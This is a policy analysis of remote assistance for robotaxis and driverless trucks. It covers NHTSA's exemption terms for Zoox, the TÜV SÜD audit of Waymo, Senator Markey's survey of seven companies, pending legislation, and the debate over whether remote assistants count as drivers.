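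A manufacturer can ask NHTSA to change an authorization's terms, its operating locations or the capabilities it covers. Zoox could, for example, request permission for tacticians to drive stranded vehicles from a centre. This would be attractive once Zoox had thousands of robotaxis across several cities and field staff took longer to reach them. NHTSA could also tighten the rules after a crash. The terms in the exemption notice, including the oversight condition, bind each vehicle for its whole life, so NHTSA could still change what staff may do with a robotaxi years after the exemption stops covering new ones in July 2028.

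NHTSA is also preparing guidance for the whole industry, its first update to technical guidance for automated vehicles since 2017. The announcement that accompanied the grant, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, lists remote assistance among the update's subjects. The guidance would not bind Waymo or Zoox the way an exemption's terms bind Zoox.

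## Outside checks on the claim that staff only advise

NHTSA's exemption terms bind Zoox but not Waymo, so scrutiny of Waymo's remote assistance has come from other sources. An auditor examined the programme in 2025, and a senator compared Waymo's answers with those of six other companies in 2026. A safety engineer has also argued that Waymo's remote assistants are drivers, whatever the company calls them.

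### The TÜV SÜD audit

In November 2025 Waymo announced, in *Independent Audits of Waymo's Safety Case and Remote Assistance Programs*, that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had spent several months auditing Waymo's remote assistance programme and the way it manages its safety case. Waymo presented the audits as part of its own safety strategy, so it evidently commissioned them. Companies often do this, but it gives them influence over what the auditor examines and what the public sees. The announcement summarises the results but does not include TÜV SÜD's report.

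TÜV SÜD reviewed how Waymo trains its assistants and how they apply that training. Its auditors also spent several days at a remote assistance facility watching daily operations. In his February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, McNamara wrote that the audit also covered cybersecurity and evaluated whether the staff's activities met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. The auditors used the AVSC's 2023 best practice as their standard, and Waymo says they confirmed that its policies and practices followed it.

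Neither account quotes a separate verdict on remote driving, but the best practice implies one, because it covers only remote assistance and an operation whose staff steered cars could hardly adhere to it. The audit is useful evidence on this point. Auditors who watch assistants at work for several days can see what tools they have and who starts each exchange, so Waymo would have struggled to hide remote drivers from them. The audit provides less assurance about the tool for prompting a stranded car onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Nobody had used it outside training by February 2026, so the auditors cannot have watched it in service, and neither account mentions the tool.

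The audit also provides little evidence about whether a car's software refuses bad suggestions. The best practice assumes that the vehicle remains responsible for driving safely and decides how to carry out a suggestion. A company can organise its staff, training and tools on that assumption without anyone measuring how often its software catches a bad suggestion. Neither account describes a test in which assistants gave cars wrong advice. McNamara wrote that Waymo itself checks, with every software release, that its cars refuse unsafe paths. The November announcement repeated Waymo's 2024 statement that the car does not rely solely on an assistant's input, but did not claim that the car refuses bad suggestions.

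The companion audit doesn't fill this gap because it reviewed Waymo's process for assembling evidence, which can be sound even if the evidence on a particular point is weak. TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo makes safety claims, collects evidence for them and manages the process, and interviewed members of the team. It found that the process followed the AVSC's guidance on safety cases and an international standard, ISO 15026-2.

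If Waymo allowed it, an auditor could send false answers to cars in simulation or on a closed course and see whether the cars reject them. Nobody could responsibly run this test on cars carrying passengers. To be 95% confident that a car catches at least 99% of one kind of mistake, the auditor would need about 300 independent trials without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Suggested paths, traffic lights and school buses would each need their own trials, because the software has different evidence to check in each case. Waymo also logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so an auditor could look for real mistakes and see what the cars did next.

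Two months after the announcement, a remote assistant made a mistake about a school bus in Austin. The mistake doesn't contradict the audit, because a trained assistant using an approved tool can still give a wrong answer.

### Markey's comparison of seven companies

Senator Edward J. Markey's investigation covered more companies but relied on what they chose to tell him. He sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His staff followed up by correspondence in March, and his office published the findings on March 31. His main complaint was that the public could not tell how much the vehicles relied on remote staff.

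None of the seven companies disclosed how often staff intervened. Interiano wrote only that the frequency "varies" at Aurora. Nicole DuPuis, replying for May Mobility, argued that companies do not measure sessions in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. James Owens of Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial confidentiality. Tesla's published reply omits question 1(c), the one about frequency.

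DuPuis had a point, since Cruise's 2023 figures caused confusion because requests, sessions and changes of plan are different things. But regulators can prevent that confusion by defining what companies must count, as NHTSA did when it required Zoox to report every unplanned confirmation.

Markey's office treats the frequency of remote assistance as a guide to a vehicle's "true level of autonomy". It also argues that a vehicle that pulls over when it loses contact with its assistant must rely on timely human information. This argument doesn't distinguish between needing people to finish a trip and needing them to avoid a crash. A vehicle that can always stop safely without an answer needs them only to finish its trip. But if it stops across a junction or in front of an ambulance, the loss of help becomes a safety problem for other people.

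The March correspondence included latency figures missing from the companies' letters. Zoox reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported one of 500. Nuro reported a one-way latency of 200 milliseconds. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and 80 to return.

Adding the delays in both directions gives 380 milliseconds for Motional and about 400 for Nuro, compared with about 300 for Waymo's American centres and 500 for its Philippine ones. Motional and Nuro keep their assistants in the United States, yet their delays fall between Waymo's two figures. This gives some support to McNamara's argument that the network matters more than physical distance, although Waymo's overseas connections are slower than its domestic ones. The companies may also have measured delay differently, for example by including or leaving out the time a vehicle takes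 to compress its video. Markey's office acknowledged that neither research nor a federal standard had established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

### The claim that vehicles ignore dangerous advice

Markey's office reported that every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and said the school bus case cast doubt on that claim. The published letters, summarised below, are less uniform than the office's account suggests.

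| Company | Assurance about unsafe advice | Power to move or stop a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck would not accept a recommendation that was unsafe to follow | Staff cannot drive it remotely |
| May Mobility | The vehicle can "reject, adjust or delay" a suggestion | Staff cannot drive it remotely |
| Motional | The vehicle will not proceed if it detects a safety risk | Staff may direct it to move or stop in limited circumstances |
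| Nuro | The vehicle can override input that could create a risk | Staff do not directly drive it |
| Tesla | No general assurance; remote actions take place within a "safety envelope" | Staff can nudge the car or, as a last resort, drive it |
| Waymo | The car can refuse guidance it considers unsafe | Staff can prompt a stranded car onto the shoulder |
| Zoox | The robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality | Staff do not "tele-drive" it |

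Tesla is the clearest exception, because it did not say in its published letter that a car would ignore a dangerous instruction, though it may have done so in later correspondence. Motional's assurance depends on whether the vehicle detects the risk, and Waymo's on whether the software assesses the guidance as unsafe. The school bus case, which involved a Waymo car, is compatible with both assurances but would be much harder to reconcile with one as broad as Zoox's.

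The case is strong evidence that a driverless car can act on dangerous advice, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Markey's office could also have cited the red light case in San Francisco in January 2024, when another Waymo car acted on a wrong instruction. Instead it asked whether the assistant in the bus case had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The NTSB had already placed the assistant in Michigan, so the assistant probably had an American licence. The bus had its stop arms out before the car sent its question, so a delay of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to explain the bad advice.

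Steakley, replying for Tesla, acknowledged that the company's operators can drive its cars remotely. They can take control only when a car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and they can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or field worker. Before accepting commands, the system checks the connection and the car's condition. Steakley did not say whether the software can still reject a steering or speed command once a person is driving.

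May Mobility's staff can only suggest or approve driving choices, which the vehicle must validate. But those choices may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, so an assistant's approval can widen what the vehicle is allowed to do. A Waymo assistant did the same by suggesting a path through a private driveway.

### The bill Markey promised

Senator Edward J. Markey plans a bill that would set standards for where assistants work, what qualifications they need and how long messages may take, and would require companies to report on their remote operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). His office said in March that he would introduce it "soon", but he does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends in January 2027 will lapse.

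Markey introduced a separate bill, the AV Safety Data Act, on 29 January, five days before he wrote to the companies. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), it would make NHTSA require reports on miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries. Counting stoppages could reveal some failures of remote assistance, such as a car left waiting in the road for an answer. The reports would not cover a wrong answer that let a car keep moving, unless someone was hurt.

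On 22 May the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62–2 to advance the BUILD America 250 Act, which would create a federal framework for driverless commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) explain in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that the bill would count time spent monitoring these vehicles as driving time under the limits on drivers' hours. A new committee of industry, labour and safety representatives would consider how many vehicles one remote worker may be responsible for. Despite the article's title, the full House had not voted on the bill when the article appeared in June.

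The bill would require remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers to be in the United States, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. The law firm thought this probably reflected the concerns raised at the Senate hearing. Senator Markey's office said Florida was the only state with such a rule for remote operators when he wrote to Waymo in February. The House framework would not apply to robotaxis, so it would not affect Waymo's Philippine centres. In June the Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly working on a broader bill that would also cover passenger vehicles.

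### Koopman's argument that assistants are drivers

Markey wanted rules for remote assistants but did not insist on calling them drivers. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, goes further. He first published the essay in February 2025 and later updated it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies separate driving from assisting because a driver is responsible for safety and an assistant supposedly is not.
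2. In practice, remote work covers a spectrum of roles, and an assistant's mistake can make a vehicle do something dangerous.
3. In San Francisco, an assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green, and the car entered the junction. Whoever decides to enter a junction against a red light is normally considered the driver.
4. The assistant therefore did part of a driver's job. More generally, anyone whose input "proximately causes a mishap" is a driver, whatever the company calls them.

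Koopman concludes that, for current systems, any remote assistance involving vehicle motion should probably count as driving. This test is broader than the earlier one based on causing a mishap, under which the assistant's status could depend on whether a moped happened to be crossing. The motion test would make the assistant a driver either way, but it would also cover someone who identifies an empty bag and tells a vehicle to proceed, which is one of J3016's examples of assistance.

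The third step is open to challenge because people often influence a manoeuvre without driving. If a passenger says a light is green and the person at the wheel sets off without looking, the person at the wheel is still the driver. Similarly, under J3016, a police officer who tells traffic over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign is not driving.

But the comparison with the passenger is imperfect because a robotaxi has no person at the wheel with a duty to look. Waymo tells passengers on a help page that the car is responsible for its own driving. In his commentary on the Senate hearing, Koopman replied that a car is not a legal person and cannot be legally responsible for anything. Someone else must answer for the decision to enter the junction, but that could be the company, without the assistant being a driver. Koopman doubts that blaming every crash on "semi-disposable" assistants would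 make roads safer, especially if they live outside the jurisdiction where the crash happens.

He separately suggests that a Waymo car drops to Level 2 while it seeks help. This counts the assistant's answer as part of the driving task. It also relies on J3016, which allows a vehicle to change level during a journey, so the car could return to Level 4 once it had its answer.

Level 2 only partly fits the San Francisco incident, because the car itself detected the moped and braked for it. There may also be no human supervising the car while a request waits for a free agent. A Level 2 car would then be travelling or waiting without the driver that level requires.

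Koopman expects robotaxis to need remote help from people for the rest of this decade and probably the next, and he does not regard that as a scandal. He thinks the important question is whether the vehicle and the assistant are acceptably safe together. He also warns that counting requests for help can harm safety if managers feel pressure to reduce them, because a car that asks less often may be taking more risks. Publishing the intervention figures Markey demands could create that pressure. Publishing the number of wrong answers assistants gave, and how the cars responded, would give companies less reason to discourage requests.

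He also doubts that a person can help quickly in an emergency, since someone who joins a chaotic scene might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it. Waymo's agents answer within seconds on average. The figures are not directly comparable, because many of Waymo's requests are routine and McNamara wrote that they are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. But a question about a school bus can look routine and still require the assistant to understand the whole scene.

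### The reply from the standard, and Miller's defence

McNamara's reply to Markey, written after Koopman first published the essay, gives the industry's opposing position. It cites J3016's definitions and the AVSC best practice, and depends on the claim that the automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task even while an assistant is helping. Wempe made the point more firmly for Motional, writing that its system "cannot cede driving authority to a remote operator".

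On this view, the assistant in San Francisco supplied a fact, while the ADS planned the move into the junction, controlled the speed, watched the cross street and braked. The empty bag example in J3016 supports this reading. Koopman can reply that recognising what is on the road is also part of the driving task, and that the assistant did this. J3016 avoids the contradiction by treating the human judgement as an input to the ADS, which makes the final decision. This argument against Koopman's reply is therefore strongest when the ADS can check that input independently.

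In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, published in the newsletter Changing Lanes, Miller (2026) defends the practice on different grounds. He argues that a good system should recognise the limits of its competence and ask for help, because the alternatives are a car that freezes and one that carries on with too much confidence. He points out that taxi drivers radio their dispatchers and truckers consult their fleet managers, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot drive. He also argues that waiting for a system that needs no help would mean waiting forever, while people continue to die in crashes that automated driving could prevent.

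Miller's argument convincingly rebuts the claim that a request for help proves a car is not really automated, but it does not justify every way of using the assistant's answer. In Miller's example, an assistant tells a car that the left lane is open at a badly marked construction site. The car accepts the guidance if it matches its own assessment of the scene and rejects it otherwise. But the car requested help because it was uncertain which lane was closed, so it may have no firm assessment to compare with the answer. Miller published the essay two weeks before the NTSB revealed that a Waymo car had accepted a wrong answer about a school bus.

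Miller compares the assistants to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without flying them. The comparison supports his claim that assisting is different from driving, but it also supports Koopman's claim that assistants have a safety role, because a controller's mistake can cause a collision. Governments license controllers for that reason. Miller accepts that the location of Waymo's staff matters. He also criticises the industry for preferring not to draw attention to remote assistance, and regulators for being slow to plan for it.

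### Facts and definitions

Koopman and Waymo could agree on everything that happened at the San Francisco junction and still disagree about whether the assistant was driving. Under J3016, that depends on how the system is designed. Koopman looks at the effect of the person's input, so for him a single answer from the assistant can count as driving. Lawmakers have to decide which definition best serves each purpose, such as licensing staff or assigning liability, and may choose differently for each.

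The wording of bills in Congress could affect which remote staff the rules cover. A House bill from the Office of Representative Fong (2025) defines remote assistance as event-driven "information or advice", much as J3016 does. The BUILD America 250 Act uses J3016's definitions for many of its terms, but Peters and colleagues report that it also refers to "remote assistants performing covered aspects of the dynamic driving task". Under J3016, a remote assistant performs none of that task. A company could therefore argue that rules for this group do not apply to its staff, while a regulator who shared Koopman's view could apply them to anyone who tells a truck that a light is green.

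Other parts of the dispute are factual, such as how often assistants give wrong answers, how often vehicles act on those answers, and whether an agent using Waymo's 2 mph tool must watch for people on the shoulder. Companies could answer these questions from their logs and design documents, and the answers would matter for safety whichever definition lawmakers chose. But Miller and Markey agree that people influence where the cars go, and differ mainly over how worrying that is. The number of sessions alone would not show which of them is right.

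A car's ability to refuse guidance from remote staff helps determine whether they count as "assistants" under J3016. If an inspector found that a car had to follow a path drawn by a staff member even when its sensors detected a hazard, the company would struggle to defend that label.
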